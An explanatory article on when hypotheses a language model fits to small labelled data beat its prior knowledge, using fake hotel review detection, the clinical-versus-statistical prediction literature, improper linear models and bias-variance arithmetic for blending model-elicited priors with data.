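# When to trust hypotheses a language model fits to small data over its prior knowledge

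## What is being compared

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict the next word by training on a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model knowledge of many subjects, so a person can describe a new case (a patient's symptoms, a loan application, a product review) and ask for a prediction. A person can also show the model some cases with known outcomes, have it write a hypothesis about what distinguishes cases with different outcomes, and apply that hypothesis to new cases. People can read, dispute and test a written hypothesis, but one based on a few dozen cases may predict worse than the model does from its prior knowledge. Which method predicts better depends on what the model already knows, how many cases it is shown, and how closely the new cases resemble them.

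### Forty hotel reviews, five ways

One small task is to decide whether a hotel review is fake, given forty labeled reviews of the same hotel, twenty by real guests and twenty fake. Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) built a collection with these numbers for *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*. They took genuine five-star reviews of twenty Chicago hotels from TripAdvisor, paid online workers a dollar each to invent others as if for the hotel's marketing department, and kept twenty of each kind per hotel. One of the fakes describes an anniversary trip with a husband, gives the hotel's full name, including "Chicago", and praises the rooms in capital letters.

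The quickest approach is *direct judgment*, in which the user pastes the new review into a prompt and asks the model whether it is fake. Researchers call this zero-shot when the prompt contains no labelled reviews and few-shot when it contains some. No one writes down a rule, and the basis for the model's answer is not visible.

A *prior-only hypothesis* is a rule, such as one for spotting fake hotel reviews, that the model writes from a description of the task without seeing any examples. The model then applies the rule to each new review. It draws on the same knowledge as in zero-shot judgment, but has to express that knowledge in a few sentences. A *data-fitted hypothesis* is a rule that the model writes, or selects from several candidates, after seeing labelled reviews. One such rule might be that fake reviews give the hotel's full name and say little about the room.

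A *fitted statistical model* needs no language model. An analyst turns each review into numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, for instance how often each word occurs, and a procedure such as logistic regression estimates a weight for each number from the labels:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₘxₘ

Here p is the probability that the review is fake. All the b's come from the forty reviews, and there may be thousands of b's if the analyst counts every word.

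*Equal weighting* doesn't estimate any weights from the data. Someone picks a few cues, decides in advance whether each one should raise or lower the score, puts them on a common scale and adds them up. With three cues (uses of "I" and "my", mentions of the city, details of the room) the score is z₁ + z₂ − z₃, where each z is the review's count minus the average count, divided by the standard deviation. A review with seven uses of "I" and "my", where the average is four and the standard deviation three, scores +1 on that cue. The averages and standard deviations come from the forty reviews, but the reviews' labels don't affect the weights. Equal weighting is one kind of *improper linear model*, a weighted sum whose weights aren't fitted to the outcome.

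Its weakness is that a sign set from the literature can be wrong. Earlier psychological research had linked lying to fewer uses of "I", on the theory that liars distance themselves from what they say. But in the hotel reviews, Ott and colleagues found that heavy use of the first person singular was among the strongest indicators of a fake, perhaps because the writers wanted to sound as if they had been there.

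Two experiments on these reviews give figures for four of the five ways. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (Qu, Guo and Wang, 2025) used an enlarged set of 1,600 reviews and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. The fitted classifier, a linear model on words, word pairs and psychological word categories, is the best one from the original 2011 work.

| Way of predicting | Labelled reviews behind it | Accuracy | Source |
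|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judgment, zero-shot | none | 66.9% | Qu and colleagues |
| Prior-only hypothesis | none | 59.9% | Qu and colleagues |
| Data-fitted hypothesis, from sample reviews | 60 | 62.7% | Qu and colleagues |
| Data-fitted hypothesis, from a regression's 30 most telling words | 1,600 | 69.6% | Qu and colleagues |
| Fitted statistical model | 640 | 89.8% | Ott and colleagues |

The model did seven points worse with a rule written from its own knowledge than with no rule at all. Its knowledge was the same in both cases, so the most likely explanation is that a few sentences captured less of that knowledge than the model could use when judging directly. Using sixty labelled reviews recovered 2.8 of those points, but that result comes from a single sample of sixty and could be due to chance. The written rules beat direct judgment only when a regression on all the reviews had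 first selected the words to explain. The fitted classifier did far better than everything else, but it was trained on 640 labelled reviews, and its performance with forty could be different.

### Two meanings of "prior"

The *model prior* is what a language model brings to a task from pretraining, before it sees any data from that task. It has no fixed form and may include the idea that liars exaggerate, a sense of what people usually complain about in hotels, and perhaps parts of a paper on fake reviews.

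In Bayesian statistics, a *prior distribution* is a set of explicit probabilities that someone assigns to unknown quantities before using the data. Suppose the wording of a review is four times as likely to come from a faker as from a guest. If half of all reviews are fake, the odds that this one is fake are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If only one review in ten is fake, the starting odds are 1 to 9, the evidence raises them to 4 to 9, and the probability is about 31%. Some of the classifiers in the 2011 experiment include such a prior, called a "class prior", but it doesn't affect the result because the collection is half fake by design. The model prior enters such a calculation only if someone prompts the model for numbers and puts them in.

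A model's prior knowledge influences the hypotheses it fits to data, even when nobody asks it to use that knowledge. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025), a survey of how language models form hypotheses, points out that one set of observations usually allows several explanations. A wet floor, for example, may mean a leaking pipe or a spilled glass. Forty reviews allow a great many explanations, and the model's prior knowledge determines which of them it proposes. *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (Liu, Yu and He, 2025) tried to separate the effect of this knowledge from that of the examples. GPT-4o wrote five rules for recognising truthful hotel reviews, once with thirty labelled examples and once with none. The best single rule was right 68.5% of the time with the examples and 69.1% without. So a rule that a model writes after seeing data may depend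 very little on the data.

A model also draws on its prior knowledge when it applies a rule, because a rule in ordinary language leaves room for interpretation. He and Chen give the example "Sam is a dragon", from which an English reader may conclude that Sam is dangerous and a Chinese reader that Sam brings good fortune. Similarly, a model applying "Fake reviews overemphasize luxury" must decide how much emphasis is too much. In *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy can depend on which model applies the rules. Hypotheses that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote from labelled hotel reviews gave 57.3% accuracy when the same model applied them and 75.3% when Claude 2.1 did.

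The contrast between data and prior knowledge is a matter of degree. Zero-shot judgment and prior-only hypotheses don't use the labels, while few-shot judgment and data-fitted hypotheses draw partly on them. A regression on word counts relies almost entirely on the labels, although a person still chose to count words.

### What makes a test fair

A rule can fit the cases that produced it very well and fail on the next one. Suppose a word has nothing to do with faking and occurs in five of the forty reviews. The chance that all five are fakes is about 1 in 42, so among a thousand such words, about two dozen will look like perfect signs of a fake by luck. *Overfitting* means building such accidents into a rule. A model prior gives some protection, because a language model is likely to pass over words that make no sense as cues. But it may also pass over real cues that seem senseless, as "Chicago"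 does to most people, though it is one of the strongest signs of a fake in these reviews.

The remedy is to test a hypothesis on *held-out data*, meaning cases that played no part in forming or choosing it. Ott and colleagues held out whole hotels, so they tested their classifier only on hotels that were absent from its training data. Choosing among hypotheses also calls for fresh data, because if a researcher tries twenty hypotheses on the same reviews and reports the best score, part of that score is luck. The 69.6% in the table has a mild form of this problem, since the regression's thirty words came from the same 1,600 reviews that were then used to test the model.

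With language models, holding data out of the experiment may not be enough, because the model may have seen them in pretraining. *Contamination* is the presence of test data, or discussion of them, in the pretraining text. The hotel reviews have been available since 2011, and Zhou and colleagues tested three models from 2023. They argue that the models had not memorised the labels, because their zero-shot scores were only 31% to 55%. This is reasonable evidence about the labels, but a model may still have read the papers that list the telltale words. If so, a "prior-only" hypothesis may come from a regression that other researchers fitted to these same reviews.

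*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a rule was derived from and the cases it is applied to. For example, the word "Chicago" is a sign of a fake review among reviews of Chicago hotels, but it is of little use in Houston, where fake reviews mention "Houston" instead. Qu and colleagues trained a regression on word counts from Chicago reviews, and it classified 74.0% of reviews from Houston, New York and Los Angeles correctly. Accuracy rose to 77.9% when they added scores for nine patterns that language models had proposed to explain the predictive words, such as that fake reviews rely on prominent place and brand names. A hypothesis stated in words can therefore still hold in new places where the weight on a single word does not.

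Four measures cover most of the results in this field.

- *Accuracy* is the share of cases a method gets right: 28 correct answers on 40 reviews make 70%. In a collection that is half fake, guessing gets 50%.
- *Correlation* runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely predictions and outcomes rise and fall together. Forecasts of 2, 3 and 4 for outcomes of 20, 30 and 40 have a correlation of 1, although all three are much too low.
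- *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random fake gets a higher score than a random genuine review. If two fakes score 0.9 and 0.4 and two genuine reviews 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75.
- *Root mean squared error* is the square root of the average squared miss, so that large misses count for more. Misses of 1 and 7 give 5, where the plain average is 4.

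Which method looks better can depend on the measure. On the three other cities, the nine patterns alone were less accurate than the word counts (71.7% against 74.0%), but they detected 86% of the fakes, while the word counts detected only 60%. Scores on small test sets are also unreliable. A method that is right 70% of the time in the long run will often score 63% or 77% on forty reviews.

### Human experts and language models

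Much of what researchers know about how overall judgment compares with simple rules comes from studies of human experts, especially clinicians. Language models resemble these experts in that both judge a case as a whole, draw on broad knowledge, and can't fully explain how they weighed the evidence. Both can also be consistently biased in one direction. Three students who judged 160 of the hotel reviews were right 62%, 57% and 53% of the time, and all three called too many reviews genuine. Taking a majority vote among them did not help, since it caught 24% of the fakes and two of the students each caught more on their own.

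Why the vote failed is clearer from a distinction that Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, applies to people and language models alike. A judge's error has a lasting part, bias, and a part that varies from one occasion to the next, noise. If the errors of k judgments each have variance σ² and correlate with one another at ρ, the error of their average has variance

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

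Averaging more judgments steadily reduces the error when ρ, the correlation between their errors, is zero, but when ρ is 0.9, twelve judgments are worth only about 1.1 independent ones. Noise may also explain the old finding that a formula imitating an expert can predict better than the expert, because the formula gives the same answer to the same case every time.

A language model may have much less of this noise to remove. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), language models voted on behalf of individual voters, five times for each. Anthropic's Claude gave the same vote all five times for more than 99% of voters, and using five runs served the worst-represented group no better than using one. Consistent answers can also be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed fifty answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level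 multiple-choice questions. On 77% of the questions, at least forty answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. Agreement was positively but weakly correlated with correctness in every condition Ding examined.

Asking different models helps somewhat. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) pooled the answers of 32 models on three language-inference tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The pooled answers matched the spread of human answers about as well as two to four independent human labels would.

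None of these tasks is review-spotting. A model that gives the same answer every time it sees an identical prompt can also change its answer when the wording or the order of the options changes, which is another kind of noise. Still, the experiments give a reason to be cautious about applying results from human experts to models. A rule can beat a clinician partly because it is consistent. If a model is already consistent, most of a rule's advantage over it has to come from the labelled cases, which can correct an error the model would otherwise repeat.

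## Clinicians, regressions and equal weights

A rule can beat an expert because it is consistent, because it uses outcome data, or both, and psychologists spent decades separating the two explanations. Paul Meehl, an American clinical psychologist, began this work in 1954 with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of about twenty studies comparing clinicians with formulas. In these studies, clinicians read the files of patients or students and predicted an outcome, such as who would respond to treatment. A researcher then put coded facts from the same files into a formula whose weights came from earlier cases with known outcomes. In every study the formula beat or tied the clinicians. The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1972) wrote in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that "the floor was a ceiling", referring to psychologists' earlier view of the formula as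 a minimum from which they could measure how much clinical judgment added.

Later reviews of many more studies reached a similar conclusion. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. The formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Clinicians did better in only a few of the 136 studies, according to a summary that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, so most of the others were close to ties. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a separate review of 67 studies, reports "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods. The average advantage is modest, but a formula also costs far less per case than an expert's time.

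As Dawes pointed out, these comparisons usually give both sides the same coded facts, so they don't test what a clinician might learn from meeting the patient. But extra information has not reliably helped clinicians. In one early study, described in *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026), the psychologist Ted Sarbin used a regression to predict students' college grades from their high-school rank and an entrance test. The regression was more accurate than clinical psychologists who had those two numbers and much more information.

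### A formula that imitates the expert

Fitting a formula requires known outcomes, which are often unavailable. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether a formula built without them could still improve on an expert. He used data on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had eleven scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long personality questionnaire. Hospital staff had diagnosed each patient as either neurotic (distressed but in touch with reality) or psychotic (out of touch with it). Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only the scores and rated every patient on an eleven-step scale from least to most psychotic.

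Goldberg then modeled each psychologist with a regression that predicted the psychologist's ratings, rather than the true diagnoses, from the eleven scores. The weights describe how that person tended to use the scores. Applying them to a patient's scores gives the rating the psychologist would have made by using the scores the same way every time.

For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the model's ratings correlated better with the true diagnoses than the psychologist's own ratings did. The average correlation was .31 for the models and .28 for the psychologists. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and compared them with the psychologists on the rest, the model was still more accurate 72% of the time. The psychologists believed that psychosis showed in the pattern of the scores, which a weighted sum can't represent, so the task should have favoured them.

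An equation that Goldberg took from earlier work shows where the gain comes from. A judge's correlation with the truth is

G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis, and Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between those two sums. C is the correlation between what each sum leaves unexplained, so it captures any valid knowledge of patterns. A model of the judge applies its weights without error, so Rₛ is 1 and only G · Rₑ remains.

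For the typical psychologist, G was .68, Rₑ .46, Rₛ .77 and C .08. The model therefore scores .68 × .46, or .31. The psychologist loses .07 of that by departing from the weights and regains about .05 through knowledge of patterns. Some of the departures come from fatigue and distraction, and others may come from steady habits that don't help.

The models' advantage disappeared when Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. The average correlated .35 with the diagnoses, and a model of the average correlated only .33. Averaging had already removed most of the random error, so modeling the average removed more of the psychologists' knowledge than of their remaining error.

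### Random weights

Dawes argued in 1971 for the natural explanation, that the model keeps an expert's knowledge and discards the lapses. He wrote "I was wrong" a year later, after asking a research assistant to test weights that had nothing to do with any expert.

The assistant put the predictors on a common scale and set their signs in advance so that higher values should mean higher outcomes. For each predictor, he drew a random number from a bell curve, dropped any minus sign and used the result as the weight. He built 10,000 such formulas for each prediction problem. On average, they did about as well as the models of the experts, and equal weights did better than either. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the results in 1974. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares them with regression on five problems. Every figure is a correlation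 with the true outcome.

| Problem | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Regression, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Illinois grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Illinois grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Oregon faculty ratings | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
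| Values of drawn ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – | .97 |

The last column shows the best that any weighted sum could have done on those cases in hindsight. The column before it is the fair test because it shows results on held-out cases.

The first row is Goldberg's set of 861 patients. With eleven scores, there were 78 patients for each weight, and the regression lost no accuracy on new cases. It beat all 29 psychologists, while equal weighting beat 24 of them. Equal weighting did rather poorly here because it used all eleven scores. Goldberg also reports that a formula that adds three scores, subtracts two and ignores the rest reached .44. Choosing the right scores improved accuracy far more than fine-tuning their weights, but someone had to learn from outcome data which five to keep.

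In the second row, eighty psychology students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of ninety others from ten facts about each, including test scores, college grades and ratings by peers. None did better than equal weighting. The regression scored .69 on the cases it was fitted to but .57 on new ones, just below the .60 for equal weights. The .03 gap is too small to mean much with ninety students. The gap between either formula and the judges is much larger, but the judges were students, whom few would call experts at forecasting grades.

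The fourth row comes from the University of Oregon's psychology department, where faculty members rated 111 graduate students several years after admission. The formulas used three predictors: Graduate Record Examination score, college grades and the selectivity of the college. Equal weighting had a correlation of .48 with the faculty ratings, regression .38 and the admissions committee .19. But the committee had changed its rating scale from year to year, and its figure covers only 23 of the 111 students. With so few students, a measured correlation of .19 is compatible with a true value from about −.24 to .56, so this row is weak evidence against the committee.

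Another problem is that the department could only rate students it had admitted. If a committee admits only the applicants it rates highly, its ratings differ little among those who get in, and this narrow range lowers the correlation. Selection also distorts the formulas' scores, because students with poor grades usually got in for some other strength, so among those admitted, good grades tend to go with weaker test scores. The restriction probably lowers the committee's correlation most, since the committee used its own ratings to choose students. The Illinois judges had not selected the students they judged, so this can't explain their poor performance.

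The difference in the table between judges and models of those judges roughly shows how much a judge gains by applying the same weights every time. For the Illinois judges, the gain was .17, most of the distance to the regression. For the clinical psychologists, it was only .03 of the .18 distance, and the rest came from better weights, which required data. A language model that is already consistent can gain only from better weights, so a fitted rule would add less if the model is like the Illinois judges than if it is like the clinical psychologists.

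All these correlations may seem low, but going from .2 to .4 is a real gain when a department makes many choices between people. For bell-shaped scores, a correlation of r means that the higher scorer of two people turns out better with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π, which is 56% at .2 and 63% at .4. A dean told Dawes that a formula correlating .4 with later ratings was no improvement on a committee at .2, because "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes thought the dean was also assuming, without evidence, that some other method could predict the remaining variation.

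### Why the exact weights matter so little

Suppose one person rates applicants by counting grades double and another by counting test scores double. If grades and test scores are unrelated, the two sets of ratings correlate at .80. If grades and test scores correlate at .50, as related measures of ability might, the ratings correlate at .93. People who disagree about the weights will therefore rank most applicants similarly, as long as they agree on the signs. Dawes borrowed the term "flat maximum" for the fact that accuracy hardly changes near the best weights.

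Adding up several weak predictors also helps in its own right. Let M predictors have an average correlation r with the outcome and an average correlation c with one another. Their equally weighted sum then correlates with the outcome at

M · r / √(M + M(M − 1) · c)

If three predictors each correlate .30 with the outcome (r) and .20 with one another (c), their equally weighted sum correlates .44 with the outcome. The sum predicts better than any single predictor because the predictors' errors partly cancel, and this gain doesn't require estimating any weights.

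Estimated weights can do better, but only with enough data to keep them from overfitting. According to Dawes, regression weights need as many as 15 or 20 observations per predictor to beat equal weights on new cases. The exact number depends on how predictable the outcome is and how strongly the predictors overlap. The table loosely fits this rule. Regression won easily with 78 patients per score and narrowly lost with at most nine students per predictor. It also lost at Oregon, where the weights came from half of the sample, about 18 students per predictor. By this rule, forty labelled hotel reviews would support weights for two or three cues.

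Much more data can be necessary when the outcome is noisy. In Harford's finance example, an investor can estimate the best mix of assets from past returns or put the same amount into each. Three economists calculated that, for fifty assets, the estimated mix would need about 500 years of data to reliably beat equal shares.

### What the experts still supply

Equal weighting needs no outcome data, but someone who knows the subject has to choose the variables. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that the way to predict well is to pick the right variables and then add them up. Dawes thought people are good at picking the variables but bad at combining them. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, for example, expert doctors examined each patient's biopsy, coded the features they saw and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation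 with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival.

Dawes's best-known formula has two variables. A physician asked whether one of these models could predict how well he and his wife got along, and Dawes proposed the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of fighting. A colleague had records from 42 couples. Of the 30 who called themselves happy, 28 made love more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love. The formula works because Dawes chose two things that matter and knew which one to subtract. Its simplicity doesn't explain its success, since, as Harford remarks, a formula based on rainfall in Nigeria would have been just as simple.

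A wrong sign does far more damage than a wrong weight. Two unrelated cues that each correlate .30 with an outcome give a sum that correlates .42, but reversing the sign of one drops the correlation to zero. The hotel reviews carry this risk, because the literature on lying had the wrong sign for "I". Equal weighting therefore applies only where a higher value of each cue points the same way, or nearly so, whatever the other cues are. Dawes argued that most of the problems in these studies meet this condition, since a higher test score is a good sign in almost any applicant. No weighted sum will predict well if the meaning of a cue reverses from one context to another.

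### Random weights in hiring

Judges can predict badly because they use poor weights or because they keep changing their weights, and Dawes and Corrigan's test doesn't distinguish the two causes. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, separated them using records of 847 people whom psychologists had assessed for management jobs. The psychologists, all with doctorates, used interviews, tests and group exercises to rate each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then rated the candidate's overall fit for the job. The outcome was a supervisor's later rating of the person's performance.

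Yu and Kuncel combined the seven ratings in several ways. In one, they drew seven random positive weights and applied them to every candidate. In another, they drew new random weights for each candidate, which imitates an assessor with no consistent policy. They repeated each procedure 10,000 times, and the table gives the average correlations with job performance.

| Sample | People | Assessors' overall rating | New random weights for each candidate | Same random weights for all | Equal weights | Best-fitting weights |
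|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial services firm | 231 | .17 | .09 | .18 | .19 | .25 |
| Food retailer, 1980–88 | 195 | .16 | .16 | .34 | .33 | .40 |
| Food retailer, 1989–99 | 421 | .13 | .12 | .24 | .22 | .30 |

At the retailer, all 10,000 sets of fixed random weights beat the assessors in both samples. The assessors did about as well as someone who picked new weights for each candidate. At the financial firm, the assessors did better than that, and fixed random weights beat them only 77% of the time, by a trivial margin on average. The last column overstates regression's accuracy because Yu and Kuncel fitted and scored those weights on the same people.

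The assessors may well have had information that the formulas lacked, such as résumés and personal impressions, but they still predicted less accurately. The formulas also relied on the assessors, whose expert judgments supplied all seven ratings. The result therefore favours having experts judge one quality at a time and using a formula to combine their ratings. Each sample also pools between 23 and 30 assessors, so part of the inconsistency may be disagreement between people who were each fairly consistent. A language model can rate all the candidates itself, which would remove that source of inconsistency.

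### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for overruling a formula. If a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. A broken leg is decisive but so rare that no one would have included it in the formula. A language model reading a free-text file could notice such a fact, but a regression on seven ratings could not.

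Yu and Kuncel give two reasons why this ability seldom puts experts ahead over many cases. Broken legs are rare by definition, and people see them where there are none, since an unusual detail makes a compelling story. In a made-up example, a formula is right in seven out of ten ordinary yes-or-no cases. An expert overrules it in twelve of a hundred cases, twice because of a real broken leg and ten times because of a detail that means nothing. The two good decisions gain two correct answers. The ten bad ones turn seven right answers into wrong ones and three wrong answers into right ones, a net loss of four. The expert ends up two answers behind the formula despite spotting both broken legs. With only four bad decisions, the gains and losses would have been about even.

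It is useful to know how often a judge who overrules a formula is correct, but few organisations keep the records to find out. A formula's mistakes are easier to notice than a judge's. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for psychosis because it made obvious errors, although no one had found a clinician who did better.

### Correlation as the yardstick

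William Remus and Lawrence Jenicke objected in 1978 to Dawes and Corrigan's use of correlations. Mistaking a psychotic patient for a neurotic one may be much worse than the reverse, and a correlation does not account for that difference. Dawes replied that most decisions are comparative. A department with ten places wants the ten best applicants, so it needs a good ranking, which correlation reflects well. He added that Remus and Jenicke had not named any weighting of the errors that would put clinicians ahead.

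The reply is convincing for admissions but less so for diagnosis. An equally weighted score can rank patients correctly without showing how likely each one is to be psychotic or what score should lead to treatment. Setting that threshold requires outcome data or a good estimate of how common psychosis is. Equal weighting therefore saves less data than it seems to when someone needs a probability.

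The main finding doesn't depend on correlation, though, because it also holds when accuracy is measured as the percentage of correct judgments. In a 1976 study by Robert Libby, 43 bank loan officers judged from five financial ratios which of sixty firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time on average, and models of the officers 72%. This was the only published case Dawes knew of in which judges beat their models, and the result reversed in a reanalysis that first rescaled some ratios with skewed distributions. Regressions by other researchers were right about 78% of the time on new firms. Using only the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities was right 80% of the time, and only nine officers did better. Dawes doesn't explain how he chose that ratio or its cut-off, and if he chose them after seeing which firms had failed, part of the 80% is luck.

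### One cue, equal weights or regression

Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested such simple methods in a 1999 contest on twenty data sets. The outcomes included house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and high-school dropout rates. The sets had 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues. The task was to say which of two objects had the higher value.

Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, explain the method with homelessness in fifty American cities. The researchers turned each cue into a 1 or a 0, usually by splitting the cities at the median, with 1 pointing to more homelessness. They used a random half of the cities for training, then tested how well each method picked the city with more homelessness in pairs from the other half. Equal weighting picks the city with more 1s. Chicago has four out of six and New Orleans has three,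 so it correctly picks Chicago. A rule called Take the Best looks at one cue at a time, starting with the one that most often gave the right answer in training, and decides on the first cue that differs. The best cue was rent control, which neither city had. The next was a low rate of vacant housing, which only Chicago had, so the rule also picks Chicago. Both methods wrongly pick New York over Chicago, which has more homeless people per million, because New York has rent control and five 1s.

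Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) give the average percentage of correct choices over all twenty data sets. Guessing would get 50%. Minimalist is a version of Take the Best that uses the cues in random order.

| Method | Cues used, on average | Correct on training half | Correct on new half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Equal weights | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Take the Best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
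| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression did best on the cases it was fitted to, but its score fell nine points on new cases, while each of the other methods fell four. The margins between the top three are small, and the design put regression at a disadvantage. Fitting to half of an eleven-object data set means fitting to only five or six objects, and reducing every cue to a 1 or a 0 discards detail that regression could have used.

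Which simple rule is best depends on how the information is spread among the cues. In four of the twenty data sets, each cue mattered more than all the weaker ones together, as with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Gigerenzer and colleagues show that no weighted sum can then beat Take the Best, provided Take the Best has the cues in the right order. Equal weighting has the advantage when many cues have similar value, because several cues can make up for an error in one. More elaborate fitting also did better than ordinary regression. On the same twenty problems, a Bayesian network, which estimates how the cues depend on one another and took days of computing, beat Take the Best by up to three percentage points on new cases.

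## How few examples make fitting lose

In the contest on twenty data sets, regression had the best score on its training cases and then lost to two simpler rules on new ones. Statisticians explain such reversals by splitting a method's expected squared error into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

If we apply the same method to many samples of the same size, we get a set of predictions. *Bias* is the gap between the average of these predictions and the truth. *Variance* is their average squared distance from that average, so it measures how much the result depends on which cases happened to be in the sample. *Noise* is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. A rule that ignores the data has no variance, but more data doesn't reduce its bias. A flexible method may have no bias and still predict badly, because its variance is large when there are few cases.

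Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, illustrate this by fitting polynomials to random samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. A polynomial's degree limits how often its curve can turn, from once at degree 2 to eleven times at degree 12. The fit to the 30 days improved with every extra degree, but degree 4 predicted the other days best. They then invented a place whose true temperature curve had degree 3, which let them measure bias and variance separately. A degree-2 curve predicted better there than a degree-10 curve, even though only the degree-10 curve could take the true shape, because the degree-2 curve's bias added less error than the degree-10 curve's variance.

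### The crossover for one coefficient

The simplest case has one predictor and one unknown, the coefficient, which is how much the outcome rises when the predictor rises by one standard deviation. Someone who knows the subject can guess it without data. If the guess is off by d, its squared error is d², however many cases there are. A regression on n cases gives an estimate with no bias and a variance of s²/n, where s² is the variance of the noise in a single case. The guess is therefore better while

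d² < s²/n, or n < s²/d²

With s² = 1, a guess that is off by 0.3 beats an estimate from 11 cases but not one from 12. Halving the error of the guess quadruples the number of cases that regression needs to match it.

Few people would hold to a guess after seeing a thousand cases. In Bayesian terms, they could give the coefficient a prior distribution shaped like a bell curve, centred on the guess and with variance t². A small t means great confidence in the guess. After n cases, the best estimate under this prior is a blend:

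blend = w · estimate + (1 − w) · guess, with w = n·t² / (s² + n·t²)

This is shrinkage towards the guess. The blend's expected squared error is w²·s²/n + (1 − w)²·d², where the first term is variance and the second is squared bias. The blend does at least as well as the plain estimate when

(1 − w)²·d² ≤ (1 − w²)·s²/n

Dividing both sides by 1 − w and putting in the formula for w leaves

n(d² − 2t²) ≤ s²

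Zou and Liu (2026) state this result as a corollary in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* and use it to study guesses from language models. The table shows the result for s² = 1 and t = 0.1.

| Error of the guess (d) | Fixed guess beats the estimate below | Blend with t = 0.1 beats the estimate up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 cases | any number of cases |
| 0.3 | about 11 cases | about 14 cases |
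| 0.6 | about 3 cases | about 3 cases |

When the guess is bad, blending hardly moves the crossover, but it reduces the error past that point. With d = 0.3 and 500 cases, the fixed guess still has a squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.004 for the blend and 0.002 for the plain estimate.

The top row also contains a useful condition. If d² is no more than 2t², the left side of the inequality is never positive and the blend wins at every sample size. A guess can thus be off by up to 1.4 times the uncertainty attached to it without ever doing worse than no guess. A guess does harm when it is overconfident, and a large error with an honest t is safe. The ideal is t = d, which gives the blend a squared error of

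1 / (1/d² + n/s²)

For any n, the ideal blend has a lower error than either the guess or the estimate alone. With d = 0.3 and five cases, the error is 0.09 for the guess, 0.20 for the estimate and 0.06 for the ideal blend.

Nobody knows d for a single coefficient. If they did, they could correct the guess. But with several coefficients, the data can be used to estimate how far off the guesses tend to be. Suppose there are guesses for the coefficients of eight uncorrelated predictors, and the squared difference between these guesses and estimates from 20 cases averages 0.16. Noise in the estimates alone would produce an average of 1/20, or 0.05, so errors in the guesses account for the other 0.11. The blend should then give the data a weight of 0.11/0.16, or about 69%. A classical theorem that Zou and Liu apply here shows that with five or more coefficients, this procedure has a lower total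 expected error than plain regression, whatever the true coefficients are.

The theorem covers only uncorrelated predictors, and it does not guarantee that the guess does better than a simpler alternative, shrinkage towards zero. For equal t, the guess does better than zero on a coefficient exactly when it is closer to the true value. Many true coefficients are small, so even a guess with the right sign can be more than twice the true value, in which case it does worse than zero.

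### How many cases per predictor

With several predictors, each coefficient adds its own estimation error. For m uncorrelated predictors, the total is roughly m·s²/n. Equal weighting avoids nearly all of it, but gives up some accuracy because the true weights differ. Call that loss D, the extra share of the outcome's variance that the best possible weights would explain. Regression comes out ahead when

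n/m > s²/D

If the best weights would explain 40% of the variance and equal weights explain 36%, then s² is 0.60, D is 0.04, and regression needs about 15 cases per predictor, the lower end of Dawes's rule of 15 or 20. If equal weights explained only 30%, six cases per predictor would be enough. Dawes's rule therefore fits cases where equal weights predict nearly as well as the best weights.

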